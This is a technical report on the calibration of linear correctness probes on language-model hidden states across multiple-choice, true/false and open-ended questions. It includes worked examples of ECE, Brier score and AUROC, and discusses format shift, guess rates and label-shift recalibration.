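# Calibration of correctness probes across multiple-choice, true/false and open-ended questions

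## What a correctness probe is, what the three question formats ask, and how calibration is measured

A correctness probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal state to estimate the probability that the model's answer to a question is right. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so readers could use this probability to decide which answers to check. The probability is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 80% of the answers given 0.8 are correct. Calibration also depends on the question format, because "correct" means something slightly different when a model picks a lettered option, judges a statement, or writes its own answer.

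### From hidden state to probability

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most of the models that probe researchers use. Each layer updates every token's list using the lists at earlier tokens. A token's list after a given layer is called a hidden state, written h, and typically holds about four thousand numbers in a model with 8 billion parameters. Because every layer uses information from earlier tokens, the hidden state at the last token of a question carries information about the whole question.

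The standard probe takes one such hidden state and applies logistic regression:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, w·h is the weighted sum of those numbers, and b is a constant. The score z = w·h + b is called the logit. It can take any value, and the logistic function σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. For example, a logit of 0 becomes 0.5, a logit of 2 becomes 0.88, and a logit of −2 becomes 0.12. Training changes only w and b, not the language model, so the probe doesn't affect the answers it scores.

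To build the training set, researchers ask the model many questions with known answers, grade each reply as correct (y = 1) or incorrect (y = 0), and record the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. The token may be the last one of the question, before the model answers, or one inside the answer. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) did this with about 20,000 questions from 16 benchmark datasets, on LLaMA-2 and Mistral models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Their probe was a small neural network on the last layer's hidden state, which is slightly more flexible than the logistic formula.

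Finally, training finds the w and b that minimize the average log loss, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. This loss is the reason the output can be read as a probability. If many answers have almost the same hidden state and 70% of them are correct, the single value of p with the lowest average loss on that group is 0.7. The constant b also makes the average output on the training set equal the share of correct answers in that set. This is because the slope of the loss with respect to b is zero at the minimum, which forces the differences p − y to sum to zero over the training set. For example, if the model got 60% of the training questions right, the probe's outputs on them average 0.6. This still holds with a penalty on large weights, as long as the penalty doesn't apply to b.

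A probe output of 0.7 means that, among answers like those in the training set, about 70% of those with that score count as correct under the researchers' grading method.

### One question in three formats

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked models the same question about the first president of the United States in several forms.

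| Format | What the model sees | What it produces | What "correct" refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice | The question and three options: (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington, (C) Michael Jackson | A letter | The letter is that of the right option |
| True/false | The question, the proposed answer "George Washington", and the choices (A) True and (B) False | A verdict | Either the proposed answer is true, or the verdict is right |
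| Open-ended | The question alone | An answer in its own words | The answer means the same as the reference answer |

Kapoor and colleagues graded multiple-choice replies by simply comparing the first token with the answer key. Open-ended replies need judgment, since "Washington" and "General Washington, who took office in 1789" should both pass. For these they used another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and checked its grades against those of human graders on five exam subjects. The accuracy computed from its grades differed from the human figure by 8.7 percentage points on average. The difference was 4.5 points for GPT-4 and 16.8 for a simple search for the reference answer inside the reply. An open-ended probe learns to predict its grader's marks, including the errors, so when the grader is several points off, a calibration error of two or three points shows little more than agreement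 with the grader.

An answer marked "correct" can be a lucky guess. A model that picks at random among three options is right a third of the time. Lucky guesses are usually rarer on open-ended questions, but Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with an exception. If the question asks for a composite number between 1 and 100, a model that picks integers in that range at random is right about three times in four.

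They also labeled questions instead of individual answers. For each question, they sampled 30 answers and trained a classifier to predict the share that were correct, which they called P(IK), for "I know". This classifier is not strictly a probe, because training also updated the whole language model, but a probe could be trained to predict the same quantity.

True/false questions need the most care because "correctness" can refer to two different labels. Suppose the proposed answer, "Barack Obama", is false and the model replies "False". The label "the proposed answer is true" is then 0, while the label "the model's verdict is right" is 1, even though the text and the hidden state are the same for both. If q is the probability that the proposed answer is true, the probability that the verdict is right is q when the model replies "True" and 1 − q when it replies "False". Anyone who confuses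 the labels will therefore mistake q for 1 − q, or the reverse, whenever the model replies "False".

Probe research mostly uses the first label. *LUMOS* (2026) pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, labels them 1 and 0, and fits a logistic regression to the hidden state at the last token. The model never gives a verdict. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, do much the same with medical exam questions. The second label is closer to what *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) calls peak scoring, which takes the model's favoured option and its confidence in that option. On a two-way question, this confidence ranges from 0.5 to 1, because the favoured option is the more probable of the two.

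The two labels also differ in what determines the share of 1s. When the researcher pairs each question with one true and one false answer, 50% of the truth labels are 1s regardless of the model, whereas the share of right verdicts is the model's accuracy.

### Calibration, discrimination and three ways to score them

Calibration is how closely a probe's scores match the actual frequency of correct answers, while discrimination is whether correct answers tend to score higher than incorrect ones, regardless of the exact scores. A probe can have either without the other.

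| Probe's score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

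ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |average score in bin − accuracy in bin|

With two bins of equal width, split at 0.5, the upper bin holds seven answers with an average score of 0.814. Five of them are correct (0.714), so the gap is 0.10. The lower bin holds three answers with an average score of 0.267. One of them is correct (0.333), so the gap is 0.067. The ECE is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.067 = 0.09.

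If each bin instead holds the same number of answers, the top five average 0.88 and four are correct, a gap of 0.08; the bottom five average 0.42 and two are correct, a gap of 0.02. The ECE falls to 0.05, although the probe and the answers are the same. With one answer per bin, the ECE rises to 0.32, because each bin's accuracy is either 0 or 1.

Papers compute expected calibration error (ECE) differently, so an ECE of 0.05 in one paper and 0.09 in another may describe equally good probes. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, and on multiple-choice questions they count only the model's top choice. Kapoor and colleagues use equally spaced bins, as do Mishra and colleagues, who use ten. Comparisons within a paper are safer if the test sets are similar in size.

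The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probe's score and the outcome, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and it needs no bins. The first answer contributes (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025. The wrong answer that the probe scored at 0.85 contributes 0.7225, over 40% of the total. The ten terms sum to 1.695, so the Brier score is 0.17. Lower is better, and a probe that always outputs 0.5 gets 0.25. Since the Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, a bad value could come from a failure of either.

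The standard measure of discrimination alone is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Six correct and four incorrect answers make 24 pairs. Four of these pairs are in the wrong order, because the incorrect answer at 0.85 outscores the correct ones at 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40, and the incorrect answer at 0.60 outscores the correct one at 0.40. The other 20 are in the right order, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83.

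Two altered probes show how much these measures can differ. One halves every score, and the other outputs 0.6, the overall accuracy, for every answer regardless of the hidden state.

| Probe | ECE (two equal-width bins) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Every score halved | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Always 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Halving the scores keeps their order, so AUROC does not change while the ECE triples. The constant probe has a perfect ECE but cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) therefore interprets ECE only alongside the Brier score and AUROC. Real predictors can also do well on one measure and badly on the other. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), which predicts a language model's sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems, reports that the predictor with the highest AUROC also had the highest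 ECE, 0.171.

### What good calibration looks like within one format

Probes can be well calibrated on questions like the ones they were trained on. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the clearest evidence. It studied six open-weight reasoning models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which write out long chains of reasoning and often reach several candidate answers along the way. The researchers split each chain where words such as "wait" or "alternatively" signal a new attempt, used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract and grade the candidate answer in each piece, and recorded the last layer's hidden state at the piece's final token. The probe could include a small hidden layer, but in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, the best settings found had no hidden layer, making the probe a plain logistic regression.

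They then tested each probe on new questions from the dataset it was trained on. Eighteen of the 24 ECE values are below 0.10, and the other six range from 0.10 to 0.14. Four of those six are noisy because they come from AIME, a mathematics competition that supplied at most 30 test problems. On the grade-school word problems of GSM8K, no ECE exceeds 0.05. The AUROC is above 0.7 in every case but one, an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 0.67 on the multiple-choice logic set KnowLogic. Their summary, an ECE below 0.1 and an AUROC above 0.7, therefore holds for most of the results but not all.

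One detail of the training should have hurt calibration. Most candidate answers from strong models are correct, so Zhang and colleagues multiplied the loss on correct answers by a weight to correct the imbalance. In theory, the fitted odds (p divided by 1 − p) then equal the true odds multiplied by that weight. For the five models whose shares of correct answers they list, the weight works out at roughly 0.4 to 1.9, where 1 means no distortion. A weight of 0.4 should turn a true probability of 0.8 into about 0.6. Yet the two probes with weights that low have ECEs of only 0.03 and 0.06, and it is unclear why.

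Results on newer models are similar. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a somewhat larger probe on the hidden states of Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters as they worked through hard mathematics problems. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 on held-out problems at both model sizes, and its scores were calibrated before any correction. It is debatable how much of this performance comes from the hidden states, since a classifier using only eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77.

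Their results also show that a probe can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated on part of the population. Some wrong attempts were recoverable until a single step ruined them. At 8 billion parameters, the probe gave 81% of these attempts a score of 0.5 or more, meaning "probably right". It could still be calibrated overall because wrong attempts were a minority of the test set.

Probes can also be poorly calibrated on new questions from the dataset they were trained on. The medical probes of Mishra and colleagues had a mean AUROC of 0.78 on new questions in the writing style they were trained on. Their raw ECE averaged 0.34 across all 16 combinations of four models and four writing styles, including the training style, and was never below 0.19 on the full held-out set. The most likely cause is the small amount of training data. These probes were trained on 800 examples, fewer than the number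 of values in a single hidden state. A probe with more weights than examples can separate its training data almost perfectly, which can push its scores towards 0 and 1. The reasoning-model probes of 2025 were each trained on between 4,000 and 9,000 examples.

When a probe is used outside the dataset it was trained on, it can still rank answers well while its probabilities become wrong, as with the halved scores. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that a linear probe was far better calibrated on factual questions than the confidence its models stated in words. On a set of mathematics problems, the probe's ranking held up, but its probabilities were no longer well calibrated. In that case the subject changed, whereas a change of format can keep the subject, and even the question, the same while altering the text the model reads, the answer it gives and the meaning of "correct".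 This report examines how a change of format affects a probe's probabilities.

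## How a change of format makes a probe's probabilities wrong

A probe keeps the same weights w and constant b when it is moved to a new question format, but its probabilities can become wrong, either because the new format changes the model's hidden states or because similar hidden states now go with a different chance of being correct. The errors mostly take three forms: the logits may all be too high or too low by the same amount, they may be too spread out or too close together, or the direction w may no longer separate correct from incorrect answers. Checking only AUROC will reveal the third error but miss the first two.

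### Shift, spread and direction

The simplest error is a constant shift. Suppose every prompt in the new format ends with the same extra instruction, and this adds the same vector d to every hidden state. The probe then computes w·(h + d) + b, which is the old logit plus w·d. If w·d is 2, answers with logits of −1, 1 and 3 now get 1, 3 and 5. If the answers are no more likely to be correct than before, the probe has become overconfident about all three. The probability rises most for the answer with the lowest logit, by 0.46, and least for the answer with the highest, by 0.04.

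A change in spread multiplies the logits instead of adding to them. Doubling the logits moves each probability towards 0 or 1, and halving them moves it towards 0.5.

| Change | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1, 1, 3 | 0.27, 0.73, 0.95 |
| Add 2 | 1, 3, 5 | 0.73, 0.95, 0.99 |
| Double | −2, 2, 6 | 0.12, 0.88, 0.998 |
| Halve | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 0.38, 0.62, 0.82 |

AUROC is the same in all four rows because the answers stay in the same order. Replacing every z with a·z + c preserves that order for any constants a > 0 and c, and so does applying the logistic function.

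A wrong direction changes the order of the scores. Suppose the answers at 1 and 3 are correct and the one at −1 is incorrect, so AUROC is 1. In a new format, the same w might give the two correct answers −1 and 3 and the incorrect one 1. One of the two correct-incorrect pairs is now in the wrong order, so AUROC falls to 0.5. No shift or stretch can put the correct answer at −1 above the incorrect one at 1. AUROC can fall well below 0.5 when what w detects is associated with correct answers in one format and incorrect answers in the other.

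Medical statisticians often move a risk model from one hospital to another, and they have standard measures for the two errors that leave the order of predictions unchanged. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes both. The calibration intercept should be 0 and is negative when predictions are too high overall. The calibration slope should be 1 and is below 1 when predictions are too extreme. In the table, adding 2 to well-calibrated logits gives an intercept of −2, and doubling them gives a slope of 0.5.

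They also show how such errors affect decisions. Two models of heart disease risk had nearly the same AUROC on two million British patients, 0.771 and 0.776, but the second overestimated risk. If treatment starts at a predicted risk of 20%, the first model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the second would select 206. Anyone who uses a fixed threshold on a probe's score to decide which answers to check faces the same problem.

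Fixing one of these errors can leave the other in place. *Individual participant data validation of the PICNICC prediction model for febrile neutropenia* tested a model that predicts infections in children with cancer. Correcting the slope left the ranking of patients unchanged, as it mathematically must, and the model still predicted 1.44 times as many infections as occurred, though the margin of error was wide.

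A shift in a probe's logits leaves AUROC unchanged only if it applies to every answer being compared. Suppose a probe gives correct multiple-choice answers a logit of 1 and incorrect ones a logit of −1, and on open-ended questions both are shifted up by 3, to 4 and 2. AUROC is 1 within each format. In a test set that mixes the formats, the incorrect open-ended answer at 2 scores higher than the correct multiple-choice answer at 1, so AUROC drops to 0.75. A low AUROC on mixed data is therefore weak evidence that the probe's direction is wrong.

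### Truth classifiers with a wrong constant or a wrong direction

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) trained classifiers to tell true statements from false ones, and these showed both a constant shift and a wrong direction when moved between topics and types of statement. The classifiers predict whether a statement is true, not whether a model's own answer is correct, and the researchers did not move them between question formats. But like the standard correctness probe, they are linear classifiers on hidden states, so both can fail in the same ways.

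The main experiments used LLaMA3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers gave it short statements such as "The city of Bhopal is in India" and recorded the hidden state at the last token. The statements covered six topics, and each had a negated version containing "not". The researchers approximated the hidden states on a given topic by a simple formula:

h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average hidden state for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for ordinary statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement, while t_P points from false to true in ordinary statements and from true to false in negated ones. A linear probe applied to this formula gives the logit

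z ≈ (w·μ + b) + τ·(w·t_G + p·w·t_P)

The first bracket is the same for true and false statements, so a topic with a different μ shifts every logit by a constant. The second bracket sets the gap between true and false statements. If w·t_G is 1 and w·t_P is 0.5, ordinary true statements score 1.5 above the midpoint and ordinary false ones 1.5 below it, but for negated statements the distance is only 0.5. If w·t_P is 2, the bracket is −1 for negated statements, and the false ones score higher than the true ones. Real hidden states also vary for reasons unrelated to truth, so a narrower gap usually lowers AUROC somewhat as well.

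Bürger and his co-authors trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. On the 1,496 statements about cities, t_G separated true from false statements perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. Yet the classifier labelled about 200 false statements as true. These were its only errors, and a different constant term in the classifier would have fixed them all. The same happened with negated statements about cities and about Spanish translations. On statements about where inventors lived, however, t_G itself did not separate true from false accurately, and the same was probably true of general science facts.

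In a further test, which came closer to a change of format, the researchers applied classifiers trained on these simple statements to LLaMA3-8B's replies in role-played conversations, such as an estate agent answering a question about a house with hidden termites. There were 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. The researchers' own method, which learns t_G first and fits the constant afterwards, had an AUROC of about 1.00 but made about eight errors. Six to eight of these were lies classified as true, which again suggests a bad constant. Ordinary logistic regression had an AUROC of only 0.86 and made about 22 errors, mainly because of its direction.

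Bürger and colleagues suggest that logistic regression does worse because it fits the direction and the constant at the same time. They think a direction learned separately carries over better, but a constant that also carries over is harder to find. Their hypothesis is based on about a hundred replies from one model. Most correctness probes use logistic regression, so if the hypothesis holds for them, many may have a worse direction than necessary.

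Later work suggests that how well a direction carries over depends on the layer and the model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes on layers 4 to 10 that were trained on simple facts had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated versions of those facts, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. Similar probes on the middle layers carried over well. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes carried over to negated statements on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B but on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

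Probes on larger models can also fail on a new type of data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses Llama-3.3-70B as its main model, and every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the type of data it was trained on. But a probe trained on one kind of lying had an AUROC of only about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. Training on all the types together gave a high AUROC on each of them, so there was a direction that worked for every type, and training on one type had not found it.

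Correctness probes have transferred between subjects with mixed results. Zhang and colleagues found that probes on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model kept their ranking ability and calibration between two mathematics datasets, but did not transfer reliably from logic to mathematics. Kadavath and colleagues' classifier, trained on trivia, ranked arithmetic questions well but gave them poorly calibrated probabilities.

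### How lucky guesses change what a score means

A probe can also lose its calibration when the hidden states do not change, because the share of random guesses that are correct depends on the format. In a simple guess-rate model, a language model knows the answers to 40% of the questions, which it gets right in every format, and guesses at random on the other 60%. Its guesses are never correct on open-ended questions, correct a quarter of the time with four options, and correct half the time in true/false, where "correct" means that the model's verdict is right. Its accuracy is then 40% on open-ended questions, 55% with four options and 70% in true/false.

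Suppose a probe separates the known questions from the unknown ones perfectly. If it is calibrated on four-option questions, it outputs 1.0 for known questions and 0.25 for unknown ones. On open-ended questions, the answers scored 0.25 are never correct, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and the probe is overconfident. On true/false questions, the answers scored 0.25 are correct half the time, so the ECE is again 0.15, but the probe is underconfident.

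| Format | Accuracy | Lucky guesses among correct answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 40% | 0% | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Four options | 55% | 27% | 0 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| True/false | 70% | 43% | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

The probe separates known from unknown equally well in every row. AUROC still varies, because a lucky guess counts as correct but gets the same low score as a wrong answer. With four options, 73% of the correct answers are known and score higher than every incorrect one. The other 27% are lucky guesses, which tie with the incorrect answers and count half, so AUROC is 0.73 + 0.27/2 ≈ 0.86. Open-ended questions have no lucky guesses, so AUROC is 1.

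The Brier score also improves when the probe moves from four options to open-ended questions, from 0.11 to 0.04, even though the ECE rises from 0 to 0.15. Open-ended answers are easier to predict in this model, which lowers the Brier score more than the loss of calibration raises it. Researchers who compare Brier scores across formats could therefore conclude that a probe has become more trustworthy when its probabilities no longer match how often the answers are correct.

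In general, if a model answers a share k of the questions correctly without guessing, and the chance that a guess is correct changes from g to g′, the ECE after the change of format is (1 − k) × |g − g′|. The ECE is larger for weaker models because they guess more often. Between four-option and open-ended questions, it is 0.025 for a model that answers 90% of the questions correctly without guessing and 0.225 for one that answers 10%.

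Accuracy should follow the same pattern, and multiple choice should raise it more for weaker models. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), which used questions about the news, multiple-choice accuracy exceeded open-ended accuracy by an average of 11.0 percentage points for the strongest model, Gemini 3 Pro, and 21.3 points for the weakest, GPT-4o mini.

### Correcting for the new share of correct answers

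Accuracy in the example falls from 55% with four options to 40% without them. Statisticians have a formula for adjusting a classifier's probabilities to such a change, which Tasche (2025) examines in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* for uses such as predicting loan defaults. The formula is correct under an assumption called label shift, which means that the share of positive cases changes but positive and negative cases each look the same as before. For a correctness probe, the assumption is that the hidden states of correct answers have the same distribution in both formats, as do those of incorrect answers, and only the proportions of correct and incorrect answers differ.

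If the share of correct answers changes from p to q, the formula multiplies the odds of every prediction by the same factor:

new odds = old odds × [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)]

Multiplying the odds by a factor adds a constant to the logit, so a change in only the share of correct answers would produce the constant shift described above.

For the move to open-ended questions, p is 0.55 and q is 0.40, so the factor is 0.545. Multiplying by this factor lowers the odds for a score of 0.25 from 0.333 to 0.182, which gives a probability of about 0.15. The ECE falls from 0.15 to 0.09, but the probe is still overconfident about every question the model does not know, because the true value for those questions is 0. Its average output is now 0.49, above the 40% accuracy used to correct it.

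The correction fails because the probe's scores for correct answers are distributed differently in the two formats. With four options, 27% of the correct answers were lucky guesses with a low score. The formula assumes that 27% of the correct open-ended answers also have a low score, but none do. A researcher could spot the problem without grading any open-ended answers, because under label shift about 71% of the open-ended questions should get the low score, and only 60% do.

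For true/false questions, the formula raises 0.25 to 0.39, but the true value is 0.5. Adding 1.10 to the log-odds would correct the probe here, but the formula adds only 0.65. For open-ended questions, no finite constant can turn 0.25 into 0.

Tasche also gives a way to rule out label shift. Under label shift, correct and incorrect answers each keep the same distribution of scores, so AUROC, the chance that a correct answer outscores an incorrect one, stays the same. If AUROC differs between formats by more than sampling noise, something besides the share of correct answers has changed. In the example, AUROC goes from 0.86 to 1.00. An unchanged AUROC does not confirm label shift, since two formats can have the same AUROC without it.

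Adjusting predictions for a new share of positive cases can even move them in the wrong direction. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for blocked coronary arteries. In its development data, 31% of patients had the condition, compared with 44% when other researchers tested it in Innsbruck. Label shift of this kind would have made the predictions too low, but they were too high and too extreme, with an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63. Raising every prediction to reflect the higher rate would have made the overestimation worse.

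### Where the guess-rate model breaks down

Real language models can often rule out some of the options on unknown questions, rather than guessing at random among all four. Suppose the model can eliminate two options on half of the unknown questions. It then gets those right half the time, and overall accuracy rises from 55% to 62.5%. A probe calibrated on the multiple-choice questions would output 1.0, 0.5 or 0.25, and its ECE on open-ended questions would be 0.225 instead of 0.15.

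*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) points out that ordinary accuracy cannot separate a lucky guess from this kind of partial knowledge. The paper tested 31 language models with scoring rules borrowed from school exams. One rule subtracts 1/(n − 1) of a point for each wrong answer on a question with n options, so that random guessing scores zero on average. In the original example, this gives 0.55 − 0.45/3 = 0.40, the share of questions that the model knows. With elimination, it gives 0.50, even though the model still knows only 40%. Under another rule, the model lists the options it thinks are wrong and gets credit for each one, so the score shows partial knowledge. The paper found that some models, such as Llama 3.1, were reluctant to eliminate options, so the amount of elimination probably differs between models.

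Correcting accuracy for chance doesn't remove every advantage of multiple choice. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) gave models identical calculation problems with and without options, and reports that options inflated accuracy even after this correction. Answers given without options could be up to 20% off and still count as correct, so near misses do not explain the difference. However, models without options had the extra burden of writing a working program.

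The options can also give the answer away. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It was right 39% of the time on MMLU, a four-option exam benchmark where chance is 25%. If the model in the example guessed that well, the ECE on open-ended questions would be 0.23. This estimate is probably too high, since a model that can see the question may not use clues in the options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that reasoning models sometimes work out the missing question from the options and then solve it, so not all of their correct answers without the question are guesses.

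Guesses can also be biased. If a model replies "True" whenever it can't work out the answer, it is right on 50% of those questions when half of their proposed answers are true, but on 70% when 70% are true. A model with a firm misconception does worse than chance when the options include its wrong answer, because it always picks that answer.

These complications could make the gap between formats larger or smaller than random guessing predicts. In the news study, GPT-5 scored 32 points higher on multiple-choice than on open-ended questions in Arabic. Random guessing could explain a gap that large only if the questions had three options or fewer, but the gap appears to be based on about 25 questions.

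Chandak and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-7B difficult mathematics problems both with and without answer options. In 85% of the cases where the two results disagreed, the model was right only with options, which is what guessing and elimination would produce. In the other 15%, it solved the problem without options but picked the wrong one when given them. The guess-rate model cannot produce such cases because it assumes that a language model that knows an answer gets it right in every format.

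## Multiple-choice questions: what the visible options change

A model can solve a problem without options and still answer the multiple-choice version incorrectly, because it must also work out which option is right and then reply with that option's letter. Information about these two steps appears at different tokens and layers, so what a probe measures depends on where researchers place it. Open-ended prompts have no options to compare or letters to choose, so a probe that relies on either step has no equivalent information to measure.

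### From an option's text to its letter

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, followed both steps in two small chat models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using 2,365 four-option school science questions from ARC-Easy. Each prompt gave the question, listed the options on separate lines and ended with "Answer: (", so that the model's next token was a letter. The researchers trained linear probes on 90% of the questions and tested them on the rest.

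The paper's first probe read the hidden state at the line break after each option, giving four scores per question. Its AUROC was low in the early layers, rose through the middle layers and stayed high to the end of the network. The share of questions on which the correct option scored highest followed the same pattern. The paper describes the label both as the correct option and as the option the model picks. These mostly coincide on easy questions but differ whenever the model is wrong, which is what a correctness probe has to detect.

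A second probe chose among the four options from a single hidden state taken after the full list. At the line break after the last option, before the word "Answer", the probe could identify the winning option in the middle layers. At the tokens of "Answer: (", it did poorly until the late layers, then improved sharply.

Wong and colleagues tested whether this probe was reading an option's place in the list or its letter by shuffling the letters and leaving the texts in their original order. For the question about the first president, the list might become (C) Barack Obama, (A) George Washington, (B) Michael Jackson. The right answer is still second in the list, but its letter is now A. They applied the probes without retraining to the shuffled prompts.

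| Where the probe reads | Finding the right option's place in the list | Finding the right option's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Line break after the last option | Accurate in the middle layers | Fails in every layer |
| "Answer: (" | Fails in the last layers | Almost perfect in the last layers |

The models therefore seem to choose a position in the list first and convert it into a letter just before replying. To test whether the models use this information, the researchers took the part of the hidden state that the second probe reads and replaced it with its value from a different prompt. Doing this at the line break barely changed the reply, but doing it at the final bracket changed the reply completely. The scores of individual options mattered earlier. Swapping the first probe's reading between the right option and a wrong one moved the model's preference 75 to 87% of the way to the wrong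 letter in Llama, and 38 to 45% in Qwen.

A probe at an option's text thus estimates whether that option is right, not whether the model's answer is. One option in four is correct, so the probe's outputs average 0.25 however accurate the model is. Its score for the option the model picked can also be miscalibrated as a probability that the model's answer is right. Suppose the probe gives 0.6 to 100 options, 60 of which are correct. If the model picks 70 of these options and 55 of those are correct, its answers with a score of 0.6 are right 79% of the time. The probe is then underconfident on the chosen options, even though it is calibrated across all options.

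The order of the options matters too. The hidden state at option A contains no information about options B to D, because the model has not read them yet. Wong and colleagues found that the hidden states at later letters differed depending on whether the option just before them was correct, most clearly in a simple task where the prompt states an object's color and then asks for it.

Both models were small and answered immediately with a letter. Models that write out their reasoning before choosing may settle on an option at a different point.

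### Knowing the right option and picking it

Even at a single token, the hidden state can favor one option as correct while the model is about to pick another. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, measured how often this happens. They trained two linear probes at the last token before the reply. The "knowledge" probe learned to predict the correct option, and the "prediction" probe learned to predict the option that the model would pick. The prediction probe was often more than 90% accurate. The results for the knowledge probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct varied widely between benchmarks:

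| Benchmark | Model's accuracy | Knowledge probe's accuracy | How often they chose the same option |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 57% | 76% | 62% |
| BBQ-Age (age stereotypes) | 60% | 89% | 59% |
| GSM8K with options (word problems) | 33% | 37% | 54% |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 55% | 55% | 91% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 85% | 85% | 98% |

A correctness probe has to combine information about which option is right with information about which one the model will pick, because neither is enough alone. If q_j is the probability that option j is correct and the model picks option m, the probability that its answer is correct is q_m.

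A linear probe cannot directly compare the option that the hidden state indicates is correct with the option the model will pick. For a question with two options, let k be 1 if the hidden state indicates that A is correct and −1 if it indicates B. Let m be 1 if the model will pick A and −1 if it will pick B. The answer is probably right when k and m match. A linear probe computes u·k + v·m + c, with weights u and v and constant c. Its scores for the two matching cases add up to 2c, and so do its scores for the two mismatched cases. Therefore, no choice of weights can score both matching cases above both mismatched ones. A probe with a hidden layer can learn whether k and m match, but logistic regression has to use some other sign of an error, such as a general indication that the question is hard.

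Mismatches are also more useful on some benchmarks than on others. On TruthfulQA, the accuracies and the rate of agreement imply that Llama was right at least 77% of the time when it agreed with the knowledge probe and at most 24% of the time when it didn't. On ARC-Challenge, Llama was wrong on 15% of the questions but disagreed with the probe on only 2%, so they shared most of their mistakes. A correctness probe that learned to treat mismatches as errors on TruthfulQA would miss most of the errors on ARC-Challenge and probably be overconfident there.

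It is less clear that the knowledge probe measures the model's knowledge. Researchers train it on the right answers, so it can also learn patterns specific to the benchmark. For example, the right answer to about half of the BBQ questions is "undetermined". Llama chose this option 13 to 27% of the time, while the knowledge probes chose it 38 to 51% of the time. Park and colleagues suspect that the model gives definite answers too readily, but the probe may have learned that "undetermined" is often right. The probes also transferred poorly between most benchmarks, as one would expect if they had learned such patterns.

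Some evidence does favor real knowledge. Probes trained on TruthfulQA worked somewhat on BBQ-Age, even though the two benchmarks differ in the number of options and how they are labeled. Park and colleagues also adjusted Llama's hidden states so that its choice followed the knowledge probe more closely, which raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA from 57% to as much as 74%. This shows that the probe's information is usable, though the adjustment could pass on a learned habit as well as a fact.

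### Are the model's own option probabilities calibrated?

Language models also produce a probability for each letter without any probe. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that when the prompt showed lettered options, these probabilities were well calibrated in Anthropic's largest pretrained models, which had up to 52 billion parameters. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt, and was worse when the model had to write out an option's text instead of its letter. They also argued that the prompt must show the options for the model to be calibrated, because the model would otherwise split its probability between "Washington", "George Washington, the first US president" and other ways of giving the same answer.

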